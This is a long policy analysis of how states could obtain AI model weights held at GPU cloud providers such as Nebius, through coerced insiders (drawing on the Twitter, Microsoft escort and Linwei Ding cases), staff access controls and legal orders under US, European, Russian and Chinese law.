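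Tuul's argument is weaker for engineers who have emigrated for good, since Russia has trouble enforcing a duty of loyalty in Amsterdam. It also doesn't cover Volozh, who is no longer a Russian citizen. Russia can put more pressure on people who have relatives or property there or need to travel there, whatever their citizenship. Checking only citizenship would therefore flag some engineers Russia can't pressure and miss some it can.

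Estonia could not screen Nebius under its ordinary foreign investment rules because the company is registered in the EU, so Erkki Keldo, the economy minister, had to rely on consultations and warnings. He told ERR that he saw nothing wrong with the company, a Dutch firm under no sanctions that had already built several such sites in the EU, though he thought Estonians were more sensitive about Russia than people in some countries further west. He was firmer in ERR's *Keldo Nebiusest*, saying that the site was a purely private investment but that the government had to keep sensitive data and technology away from hostile states. He added that Estonia would not warmly welcome people with Russian backgrounds and contacts.

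Nebius's spokesman, Tom Blackwell, replied that the company does nothing in Russia and never will. In ERR News' *Nebius representative*, he called the several hundred engineers who came with Volozh a tremendous asset and said they now live in Amsterdam, elsewhere in Europe and the United States. He also called Nebius a completely new company and said he would not describe it as having a history with Yandex. The business is new, but his claim about its history doesn't fit Nebius's annual report, which traces the parent company to 2007 and the Finnish data center to 2015. Blackwell's case would have been stronger if he had acknowledged that history and explained which engineers can access customers' data.

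Miko Niinemäe, speaking for the Estonian developers, heads Tensor Estate, the investor group that recently bought into the landlord. He told ERR that his company had approached the Estonian security agencies to discuss the risks, and that Finland's authorities had looked into Nebius and approved everything. Niinemäe is a business partner with money at stake, and ERR's report quotes no Finnish official. It is also unclear what the Finns would have approved. Permission to run a data center, for example, would not involve checking who can log in to it from abroad.

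The cabinet discussed Nebius in August, and Keldo said the talks would continue in the following weeks. On September 11 Деловые ведомости still described Niinemäe and his partner Martin Salo as launching a billion-euro AI factory. By early October 2026 there was no public sign that the cabinet had restricted the project or formally cleared it.

Vetting the technicians at Hüüru would also leave out any Nebius engineers who log in from elsewhere in Europe. Estonia has no obvious way to vet them, and the countries where they live may not share its concern.

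### What the customers' trust is worth

A representative of Greenergy, the data center at Hüüru, defended Nebius as probably one of the most thoroughly vetted organizations there are, according to ERR News. The representative said Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, the US government and the New York Stock Exchange had trusted it. Nebius in fact trades on Nasdaq, and an exchange checks a company's finances and disclosures rather than its engineers. Nvidia sells chips to Nebius and owns part of it, so Nvidia profits when Nebius grows. The representative did not specify any decision by the US government.

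The large contracts are better evidence that Nebius has separated from Russia. Besides the Microsoft deal, Nebius signed one with Meta in November 2025, worth about $3 billion. In early 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, chose Nebius to build a national supercomputer. These customers have skilled security teams and a lot to lose, and they can demand inspections and documents that outsiders never see. It would be surprising if all of them had missed a continuing connection to Russia, such as administrators working from Moscow or a hidden Russian shareholder.

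Their vetting is much weaker evidence that Nebius has no covert recruit on its staff. A customer usually checks certifications, ownership, sanctions lists and technical controls, and may repeat the checks once a year. It can't easily discover that someone has threatened an engineer's brother, and neither can Nebius. Customers also accept risks for commercial reasons, including the scarcity of GPUs. Microsoft might have found a weakness and dealt with it by encrypting its files, bringing its own administrators or keeping its most valuable models elsewhere. None of these customers has published its findings or disclosed which models, if any, it keeps on Nebius's machines.

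A check for one customer may not protect another either. Microsoft's contract is for dedicated capacity in Vineland, New Jersey. Blackwell told ERR News that Nebius sees the big technology contracts as a way to fund its core business, a cloud shared by many customers, from startups to banks. A startup that puts its model weights on the shared cloud can't assume that it gets the controls Microsoft negotiated.

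In September 2026 Palantir, the American data-analysis company that works for US military and intelligence agencies, chose Nebius as its preferred partner for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, meaning computing that lets customers keep control of their data and models. Nebius's machines will operate inside Palantir's own security perimeter, and Palantir's software will control authorization and keep customers' work isolated, according to Ведомости's *Palantir и Nebius объявили о партнерстве в сфере ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). The announcement describes a service for commercial organizations, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon has cleared Nebius for classified work. Palantir is also adding a layer of control between Nebius and the customer, which suggests that it does not trust Nebius blindly.

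The reaction in Russia was hostile. Andrei Medvedev, a manager at the state broadcaster VGTRK and a deputy speaker of Moscow's city parliament, wrote that Volozh would surely tell Palantir everything he knew about the Russian technology sector, according to RTVI. This hostility makes it less likely that Nebius's leadership is secretly helping the Russian state, but it does little to rule out coercion. A partnership with a company that helps Ukraine's armed forces makes Nebius a more attractive target and gives Russian intelligence more reason to pressure engineers who have family in Russia.

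There appears to be no published evidence that a Russian agency has entered Nebius's systems or obtained a customer's data through its staff. The Estonian coverage includes no such case, even though journalists, ministers and a security service were looking at the company. That is some evidence that none has occurred, though Kapo would have reasons to keep quiet about an investigation. Nebius could supply the most useful missing facts by publishing how many people can reach customers' decrypted weights, how many of them have close family in Russia, and whether any of them can act alone.

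## Engineers and support staff abroad with privileged access

Like other cloud providers, Nebius has engineers in one country who can repair machines in another. Customers expect help at any hour, and a provider with staff in several time zones can offer it without night shifts. Good engineers are also scarce, so providers hire them wherever they live. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The danger depends on what each person's job lets them do and who can put pressure on them.

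### What each job can reach

The table describes typical jobs at a GPU cloud without confidential computing. Providers divide the work differently, and at a small provider one person may do several of these jobs.

| Job | Systems it touches | Way to the weights | Possible from another country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site reliability engineer, who keeps the service running | Control plane, host machines, monitoring and logs | Direct on managed clusters and most virtual machines | Yes |
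| Hypervisor or firmware developer | Source code and the system that builds software from it | Through a software update | Yes |
| Storage administrator | Disks, backups and sometimes encryption keys | Direct, unless only the customer has the keys | Yes |
| Support agent | Customers' messages and account settings | Usually none, unless the agent can log in as the customer | Yes |
| Data-center technician | Servers, disks and cables | By tampering with a running machine, or by taking disks and obtaining the keys | No |
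| Contractor | Whatever the contract covers | The same as an employee in that job | Depends on the job |

Site reliability engineers usually have the broadest access, because they may have to fix a failure in almost any system at any hour. On a managed cluster, such an engineer could copy decrypted model weights while appearing to make a repair.

A hypervisor or firmware developer might never log in to a customer's machine. The developer writes a change, a colleague reviews it, and a build system compiles and signs it. The control plane then installs the resulting program on perhaps thousands of servers, so hidden code could reach far more customers than one repair session could. Stealing model weights this way is slower than logging in, because the developer has to get the code past the reviewer and the code then has to send the weights out without anyone noticing the traffic.

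Storage administrators routinely make snapshots, which are copies of a disk's contents at one moment, so a stolen copy can look like an ordinary backup. Support agents mostly see messages and account settings. They become a risk if they can reset a customer's password, or if a customer with an urgent problem gives them a login.

Only technicians have to be on site, and even they may be following instructions from an expert abroad. When a provider uses contractors, another company hires and vets them, so the provider may not know exactly who does the work or where that person is.

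### Saudi recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of two Twitter employees shows that what a state obtains depends heavily on its recruit's job, though Twitter did not host AI models.

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, worked at Twitter, where he looked after prominent users in the Middle East. His contact with the Saudi government began in April 2014 with a routine request to verify a news personality's account, according to The Register's *Ex-Twitter staff charged with spying for Saudi royals* (2019). That December, a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a luxury watch. Abouammo then began looking up private information about critics of the royal family. The official also sent $200,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*.

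Abouammo could look up only a few users at a time. In February 2015, he introduced his Saudi contacts to Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen and site reliability engineer at Twitter, according to BuzzFeed News, citing the FBI's complaint. Alzabarah allegedly began pulling user data in May and accessed data on more than 6,000 users within six months. He opened the records of about 5,502 of them on a single day in June, according to Claims Journal's *Spies in Silicon Valley* (2020).

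The Saudi government had already requested data on 33 of these users through Twitter's formal channel for emergencies, and Twitter had agreed in at least five instances. An insider could supply the rest of the data without Twitter's lawyers seeing a request.

Alzabarah did not need this access for his work. According to the complaint, as quoted by SecureWorld, a Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" rights, meaning old permissions that nobody had removed.

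Twitter confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next morning. He later ran an arm of the crown prince's foundation and has never stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent and other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors should not have tried Abouammo in California on one charge, over a fake invoice he gave the FBI, because he had made the invoice at home in Seattle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling did not address whether he had worked for the Saudis.

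### How a state gets an employee's help

The Saudis recruited Abouammo gradually. They first asked for a favor that was part of his job, then for a tour of Twitter's headquarters, and only later gave him the watch and the money. By the time such a recruit realizes what the relationship is for, he may already have done something he can't admit to his employer. A former colleague told BuzzFeed News that nobody at Twitter had warned the team to expect such approaches. Another said that American, British and Israeli agencies had also pressed the team for private information, and that he had often refused.

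Alzabarah seems to have wanted a career more than money. The FBI recovered a note in which he hoped for a permanent position at the Saudi official's charity that would secure his and his family's future. A promised job involves no bank transfer that investigators could find, and a state can offer one to any citizen who might want to return home.

Threats, usually against relatives, work even on people who don't sympathize with the state or want its money. An engineer whose parents the police have visited may not tell the provider, because the provider can't protect the parents and might take away the engineer's access or job.

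A state can also rely on a legal duty to cooperate. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, that any Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from security forces or law enforcement. He said Chinese intelligence could place a professional in a support job or question the people who already do that work.

### Residence, citizenship and family

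These methods depend on where a person lives, which citizenship they hold and where their family is.

A state has the most direct power over engineers who live there. Its police can detain them, take their laptops, or stand behind them while they log in. They can do the same to foreigners, such as a German engineer on a two-year posting in Beijing or an American engineer who visits for two weeks with a work computer.

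People who have emigrated, like the former Yandex engineers at Nebius, may still need things their home state controls, such as a new passport, but citizenship alone is a poor guide to how much pressure a state can put on them. An American citizen in Seattle whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier for China to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Canada.

Providers can check residence most easily, since they know where they employ people and can see where logins come from. Personnel files record citizenship. Family ties are the hardest to check because they change when people marry or relatives move, and questions about them are intrusive.

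### Microsoft's digital escorts

Since 2011, cloud companies that sell to the US government have had to explain how they will screen people who work with federal data. The Defense Department also requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen or permanent resident. This was a problem for Microsoft, which had large operations in India, China and the European Union. Dudley and Burke (2025) revealed in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* that the company got around it by using an American as an intermediary between the foreign engineer and the machine.

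Staffing companies hired these Americans, who had security clearances and were known as "digital escorts". In a typical session, an engineer abroad briefly described a job, such as changing a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to find a fault. The escort then copied the engineer's commands and pasted them into the government's cloud, for which the engineer never had a login. The systems held the government's most sensitive data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

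The supervision was weak because the engineers knew much more than their escorts. Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience who were paid barely more than the minimum wage. One told Dudley and Burke, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Around 2016, a project manager involved in hiring escorts warned Microsoft that people on such low pay might not have the "right eyes" for the job, according to ProPublica.

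Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review called Lockbox checked requests for safety. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the program, said that audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. But if someone runs commands without understanding them, the person who wrote the commands effectively controls the machine. The logs might have exposed a malicious command later if someone skilled enough read them.

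Microsoft said it had described the escorts in documents it gave the government, but the Pentagon's IT agency learned of them only when ProPublica asked for comment. The security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China, according to a copy ProPublica obtained.

Changes came quickly after the article appeared on July 15, 2025:

- On July 18 Microsoft announced that engineering teams in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. It would not tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them, and it confirmed that it had used similar escorts in another government cloud, called GCC.
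- In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an audit of the program and an investigation of the China-based engineers' work.
- In September the Pentagon banned its IT suppliers from using staff in China on its systems. Foreign engineers may still help if they come from countries that are not adversaries, but the escorts must be technically qualified and the supplier must keep a record of what the engineers do, as ProPublica reported.
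- In December Congress put the ban into law. The defense secretary must bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. He also had to brief Congress by June 2026 and must do so annually for three more years.

The word "indirect" covers an engineer who dictates commands to somebody else. The scope of the ban is less clear, because ProPublica describes it both as covering people based in those countries and as covering people from them. A Russian engineer living in Amsterdam would be barred only under the second description.

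ProPublica covered the story again in a July 2026 podcast, *How Microsoft's "Little Workaround" Created a Major Pentagon Threat*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, and no case of Chinese intelligence using an escort session is publicly known. The affair does show that exposure lasted nearly ten years at one of the world's most experienced cloud companies, even though the customer had unusually strict rules. The new restrictions protect only the Pentagon's systems, so a private AI developer has to ask its provider who writes the commands as well as who enters them, and put limits on both in the contract.

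### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They described the kind of system on which a provider stores and runs model weights, but did not include any weights.

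While at Google, Ding discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said an intern used his ID card at Google to make it appear that he was in the office while he was in China promoting his company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

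In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding had applied to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after he copied the files.

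Ding is appealing his theft convictions, which still stand. On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the usual range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for a systematic theft. The State Department has also imposed sanctions on Ding's business network.

Ding's case shows that an insider can copy secret files for about a year at a company with excellent security engineers and keep his job until he resigns. Copying weights should be easier to notice, because the files are far larger. After the August ruling, the case is poor evidence of Chinese state espionage inside AI companies, though people often cite it as proof.

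### How the number of staff affects the risk

Suppose a provider has 200 employees with privileged access, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of coming under a state's control. The 0.1% is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the 200 comes under a state's control in a year is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With ten privileged employees, that chance is about 1%.

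The risks are unlikely to be independent, because a state that wants one provider's data will approach several of its people in the same year. Suppose a state targets the provider in one year out of ten. In that year each employee has a 1% chance of giving in, and in other years nobody does. Each person's average risk is still 0.1% a year, but the pattern for the whole group is different:

| | Independent risks, 200 staff | One state targets the group, 200 staff | One state targets the group, 10 staff |
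|---|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised in a year | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Two or more compromised in a year | 2% | 6% | 0.04% |

Targeting makes incidents rarer but more likely to involve several employees at once. In the year of a campaign, there is an 87% chance that a state will gain control of at least one employee at a provider with 200 privileged staff. The risk of a state controlling two or more employees matters most to providers that require a second employee's approval, because that rule fails if the state controls both.

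An intelligence service would look for an employee with broad access and a weakness it can use, such as debts or a sick parent back home, so the average risk across staff matters less than the risk from the most vulnerable person. But any employee it approaches might warn the provider, so trying dozens of people is risky.

Cutting the number of privileged staff is still one of the cheapest defenses, but it reduces the risk by less than the table suggests if the state puts more effort into targeting each of the ten who remain.

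### Controls on privileged staff

A provider can give engineers no standing access and instead require them to request, for a particular repair, access that expires after an hour or so. This would have removed Alzabarah's leftover permissions. A state that has recruited an engineer would then have to wait for a suitable fault or get the engineer to cause one.

Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. Microsoft's escorts show that the second person must understand the action and have the time and standing to refuse it. The arithmetic above suggests that the two employees should also have little in common. If both have family in the same country, one state could pressure both.

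Session recording keeps a copy of everything an engineer does on a machine. It deters people who fear prosecution, but it does little to stop someone who plans to leave the country, as Alzabarah did. He allegedly opened thousands of records in one day in June, and Twitter did not confront him until December. Reviewing a recording six months later cannot bring back stolen weights, so an automatic alarm that cuts off unusually large transfers is more useful, as long as the engineers being monitored cannot switch it off.

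Location limits block logins from outside approved countries. They address the risks of staff living or travelling abroad, but it is easy to check the location of the wrong thing. Google's badge records apparently placed Ding in the office when he was in China. In a digital escort session, an American in the United States logged in but the commands came from China, so a check on the login's location would have found nothing wrong.

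None of these measures catches a developer who hides malicious code in an update. Reproducible builds expose tampering between the source code and the finished software, because several parties independently turn the same source code into a program and check that the results are identical. If the malicious code is in the source code itself, the results will still match, so catching it depends on careful reviewers.

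Background checks can find debts, false work histories and undisclosed jobs. The employees in the Google and Twitter cases began their misconduct after they were hired, so a check at hiring would probably have missed all three. Repeating the checks could have revealed Ding's other work. Even a recent check won't reveal a threat that someone made to an employee last week, and the provider will learn of it only if the employee reports it. Employees are more likely to report threats if the provider promises in advance that they will keep their pay and get help for their relatives.

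### Whether to screen by nationality

Critics of nationality screening object that citizenship is a poor guide to loyalty, and the cases here support them. Abouammo was a US citizen when he took the money. Ding was a permanent resident before he copied anything, so he would have met the Pentagon's requirement for handling sensitive data. A rule against Russian or Chinese citizens would also exclude people who left those countries because they opposed their governments.

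Such rules can also lead to discrimination, because a manager who has to worry about "Chinese ties" may avoid anyone with a Chinese name. That is unfair and can be illegal, since US law limits employers' ability to choose staff by citizenship or national origin, even where export rules limit what foreigners may see. It can also weaken security, because an engineer who already feels like a suspect has good reason not to report an approach by an intelligence officer.

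People who screen by nationality reply that they are judging the state's power over a person, not the person's character. A loyal employee can still give in if the police detain a relative. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, told ProPublica that he and his intelligence colleagues would have loved access like that of Microsoft's engineers in China. Because a provider can check nationality but can't detect secret pressure, a rough filter may be better than none when a single mistake could lose the weights for good.

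This reply strongly supports keeping privileged access out of countries whose security services can compel anyone present, a rule that treats a German and a Chinese engineer in Beijing alike. It also supports asking the few people who could reach decrypted weights confidential questions about close relatives. Its support is weakest for excluding every citizen of a country regardless of where they and their families live. Hegseth went further than that when he wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or access Defense Department systems. His department's September rules were narrower and let engineers from friendly countries continue under qualified supervision.

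## How a state can order a provider to hand over weights

A state can use a legal order to make a provider copy the weight files, instead of secretly recruiting one of its engineers. Unlike espionage, a legal order requires a law that covers the files and must reach someone the state can punish for disobeying.

No state is publicly known to have ordered a GPU cloud provider to hand over a customer's model weights. The closest precedents concern emails and account records. They are still useful because courts decide who must comply partly based on who can get the data, and that test applies in much the same way to model weights.

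### The steps of a legal demand

A demand can fail at any of six steps:

1. The state establishes jurisdiction, which is legal authority over the company or person it wants to order. A headquarters, a subsidiary or an employee in the country is usually enough, and some courts accept less.
2. Officials pick a statute. The police generally need a suspected crime, while an intelligence service needs a purpose such as national security.
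3. They define the scope. An order for everything in one customer's account would take in model weights without mentioning them.
4. They decide whether to keep the order secret from the customer, sometimes with a judge's permission.
5. The provider complies or goes to court. If the order is secret, only the provider can object, although the weights belong to someone else.
6. The provider's engineers carry out the order. If only the customer has the encryption keys, the state also has to get them from the customer, or make the provider capture the weights while a GPU is using them.

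Making a provider build a new tool is legally harder than making it copy a file. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI found another way in before the courts settled the dispute. Some states also want a lasting ability to read data. In 2019 Russia's FSB reportedly demanded Yandex's encryption keys.

### Possession, custody or control

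American courts ask whether a company has data in its "possession, custody or control". A company has possession of data on its own machines and custody of data it keeps for somebody else. Control is broader. Some courts limit it to data the company has a legal right to obtain, while others include data it has the practical ability to obtain.

A GPU cloud stores its customers' files on machines it runs, so it has at least custody of them. The difference between the two definitions of control matters more for other companies in the same group. For example, a European provider's American sales office may have no right to a customer's files, but an employee there may have a login that opens them.

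In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016 because the law at the time did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed that law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their possession, custody or control whether it is inside or outside the United States.

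Canadian courts have reached similar results. A Quebec court made the American company Snapchat produce information stored in California, according to the law firm McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*. Server location still matters because the country where the servers are can send its own police to them and may forbid the provider to obey other countries' orders.

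### The Canadian order to OVHcloud

In April 2024 Canada's federal police obtained an order against OVHcloud, the largest French cloud provider, and its Canadian subsidiary. The order covered subscriber information and metadata linked to four IP addresses in France, Britain and Australia, but no content, according to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian lawyer.

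OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to its French parent's data, according to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court*. In September 2025, Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice still upheld the order against both companies. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because OVHcloud has data centers there and its website presents it as one global business. She also found that the subsidiary had possession or control of the data, partly because it had once helped the police get information about an IP address hosted in Germany.

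A French "blocking statute" from 1968, strengthened in 2022, bans companies from giving foreign authorities economically sensitive information outside official channels. Violators face up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000, heise online reported. The French economy ministry wrote twice that handing the data directly to the Canadian police would be illegal. The justice ministry offered to speed up a request under the two countries' legal-assistance treaty, and OVHcloud had already preserved the data. The judge held that the police did not have to use the treaty and that France enforced the statute too rarely for prosecution to be a real risk.

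The lawyer at privacylawyer.ca objects that a subsidiary doesn't control its parent, and that OVHcloud's French parent chose to help when its Canadian office passed on the earlier request. The main precedent is also weak support for the ruling, because it involved the American website Craigslist, which had promised to obey a Canadian order, while OVHcloud's parent denied that Canada had jurisdiction. If the ruling stands, subsidiaries have a reason to stop helping foreign police voluntarily, because courts may later treat that help as proof of control.

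OVHcloud asked a higher court to review the decision in October 2025, and no outcome appears to be public. On July 31, 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. OVHcloud said it would contest the charges.

This lower court decision concerned account records, so it doesn't establish that Canada could obtain a customer's model weights. But the police used Canada's general production order, which is not limited to metadata, and the judge's reasoning about jurisdiction would apply equally to a stored file.

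### Microsoft France's evidence to the Senate

On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. He also said that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded.

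Carniaux described a legal duty, but his evidence does not show how often the United States uses it. His answer is credible because it was bad for Microsoft's business with French public bodies. A French AI developer that rents GPUs from Microsoft in Paris should expect the same answer about its model weights, because Microsoft's American parent is subject to US orders wherever the servers are.

### The powers of eight states

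The table lists the main provisions a state could use. The last column is an interpretation of the statutes, because no court is publicly known to have applied any of them to model weights.

| State and provision | Who must obey | Approval | Secrecy | Foreign reach | Does it cover stored weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CLOUD Act, 18 U.S.C. § 2713, with § 2703 | Communication and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | A judge's warrant for content | A court can forbid notice to the customer | Data anywhere in the provider's possession, custody or control | Probably, in a criminal case |
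| United States: FISA Section 702, 50 U.S.C. § 1881a (repealed, with existing orders still in force) | Communication and cloud providers, and others with access to equipment | A court approves the program for a year, but not each target | Yes | Targets foreigners abroad through US providers | Possibly, for foreign developers |
| United Kingdom: Investigatory Powers Act 2016, s. 253 (technical capability notices) and s. 99 (equipment interference warrants) | Telecommunications operators, a broad term that can include cloud providers | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Yes | Ministers can serve notices abroad, but enforcement there is limited | Yes, under s. 99 |
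| Netherlands: Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, art. 54 | Communication providers, including companies that store users' data | A minister and an independent review board | Yes | Depends on the provider's ties to the Netherlands | Probably |
| Finland: Coercive Measures Act, ch. 7 | Whoever holds the evidence | A senior police official or prosecutor can usually decide | Investigators can forbid disclosure | Mainly equipment in Finland | Yes, as evidence |
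| France: Code of Criminal Procedure, arts. 60-1 and 77-1-1 | Any person or organization with relevant information | A prosecutor, or police in some cases | Secrecy of the investigation | Mainly people and companies in France | Yes, in a criminal case |
| Israel: Criminal Procedure (Arrest and Search) Ordinance, s. 43 | Anyone presumed to have the item in their possession or power | A judge | Depends on the case | Unclear for files abroad | Possibly |
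| Russia: FSB Law, art. 13 | Organizations of any ownership | None from a court for requests for information | In practice, yes | Mainly organizations in Russia | Yes |
| China: National Intelligence Law, arts. 7 and 14 | All organizations and citizens | None from a court | Yes | The law sets no territorial limit on citizens' duty | Yes |

The CLOUD Act builds on a 1986 statute that protects and regulates stored communications. The statute probably covers model weights, because US law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of data, which would include uploading a model. It also covers content that a cloud service creates by processing what a customer sent, so a provider would struggle to argue that a model trained on its machines was never a communication. If a court accepted that argument, prosecutors could still use an ordinary search warrant, but it would not reach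 machines abroad.

A British technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out later warrants, for example by removing encryption it has applied, but does not itself order the company to hand over a file. An equipment interference warrant can then cover communications, data about the equipment and "any other information", a phrase broad enough to include model weights.

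Other laws are too narrow to force a provider to hand over weights. Section 11 of Israel's General Security Service Law lets the security service obtain telephone and internet records from telecom companies, but not the content of communications. Article 10.1 of Russia's Information Law, which Russia uses to demand encryption keys, covers users' messages. Both states also have broader provisions, listed in the table, so the limits of these laws give a developer little protection.

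Emergency powers are harder to predict. The US Defense Production Act, for instance, lets the president make companies put government orders first. Whether it could force a provider to hand over a customer's model is untested.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies order companies to help them collect foreign intelligence about non-Americans abroad without a separate court order for each target. It matters most to developers outside the United States, because an American developer counts as a US person and can't lawfully be a target. A French or Israeli developer could be targeted if an agency decided that its model contained foreign intelligence.

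Section 702 has always covered public computer storage and processing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 2024 Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. The new definition seems to include data-center landlords and repair contractors, even if they can't log in to the customer's machines. In testimony, Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute, criticized the definition for covering a "dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations".

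Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March. Existing orders to companies stay in force until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one.

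The March approval runs until March 17, 2027. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a community news report. If Congress doesn't renew the law at all, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, a test few foreign AI developers would meet.

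The renewal debate is mainly about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect a foreign developer.

### Weights in Finland, an engineer in Israel

Suppose an American developer keeps its model weights in Finland on a Dutch company's machines, and one of that company's engineers lives in Israel. Nebius has a similar structure, with headquarters in Amsterdam and a data center in Finland.

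| State | Whom it can order | What it can order them to do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer, and the provider if it does enough business there | Hand over the weights, or copy them from Finland | It needs a legal ground, and Section 702 can't target the developer |
| Netherlands | The provider | Copy the weights through the control plane | Finland may object to a Dutch order carried out on its territory |
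| Finland | The provider's local staff and subsidiary, and any landlord | Open the building and surrender disks or copies | Encrypted disks are useless without the keys |
| Israel | The engineer | Log in and copy the weights, or give up the login | The weights may not be in the engineer's power, and the provider can cut off access |

The United States has the easiest route because it can order the developer directly, without involving the Dutch company. The Netherlands has the next easiest, because a parent company can normally tell its subsidiary what to do. An order served in Amsterdam could therefore take effect in Finland.

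The Israeli order is the most doubtful. The engineer may be able to open the files but has no right to take them, and an Israeli judge would have to decide whether such access puts the files in the engineer's "power". The decision would also depend on whether the engineer has standing access or needs a colleague's approval for each repair.

Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also let a judge in another EU country, such as France, send an order for stored content directly to a provider in the Netherlands, wherever the data is. The regulation applies only to criminal cases, usually serious ones, and the order should normally go first to the company that decides how the data is used, which here would be the developer.

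Russia and China have no jurisdiction over anyone in this example. If the engineer were a Chinese citizen, China's intelligence law would require them to help, but Beijing would have trouble enforcing it in Israel unless the engineer had family in China or needed to return there.

### When two states' orders conflict

The Dutch provider could break European law by obeying an American order. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or national law. This matters for model weights because Europe's privacy rules protect only personal data.

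The protection is incomplete because, even without a treaty, a provider may obey a foreign order that is specific and proportionate if a court in the country that issued it can review the provider's objections. Many American warrants would probably qualify. The provider should normally tell the customer before complying, but not while a criminal investigation requires secrecy.

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law, but only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and that country has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The American developer in the example couldn't benefit because it is not a foreign customer.

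States can also negotiate limits in advance. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) presents the conditions behind Canada's digital agreement with the EU as if Washington had demanded them. One condition would prevent Canadian police and security agencies from having powers over cloud providers that conflict with the other side's rules on government access to data. Such a condition would address the OVHcloud dispute more directly than a ruling on virtual presence can.

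### Whether an ally's order is harmless

Allied democracies usually require a judge or an independent body to approve orders, which tend to be narrow. For example, Canada asked OVHcloud for details about four IP addresses, and France was willing to provide them through the treaty. An ally that secretly took a leading developer's model would also risk a serious diplomatic dispute.

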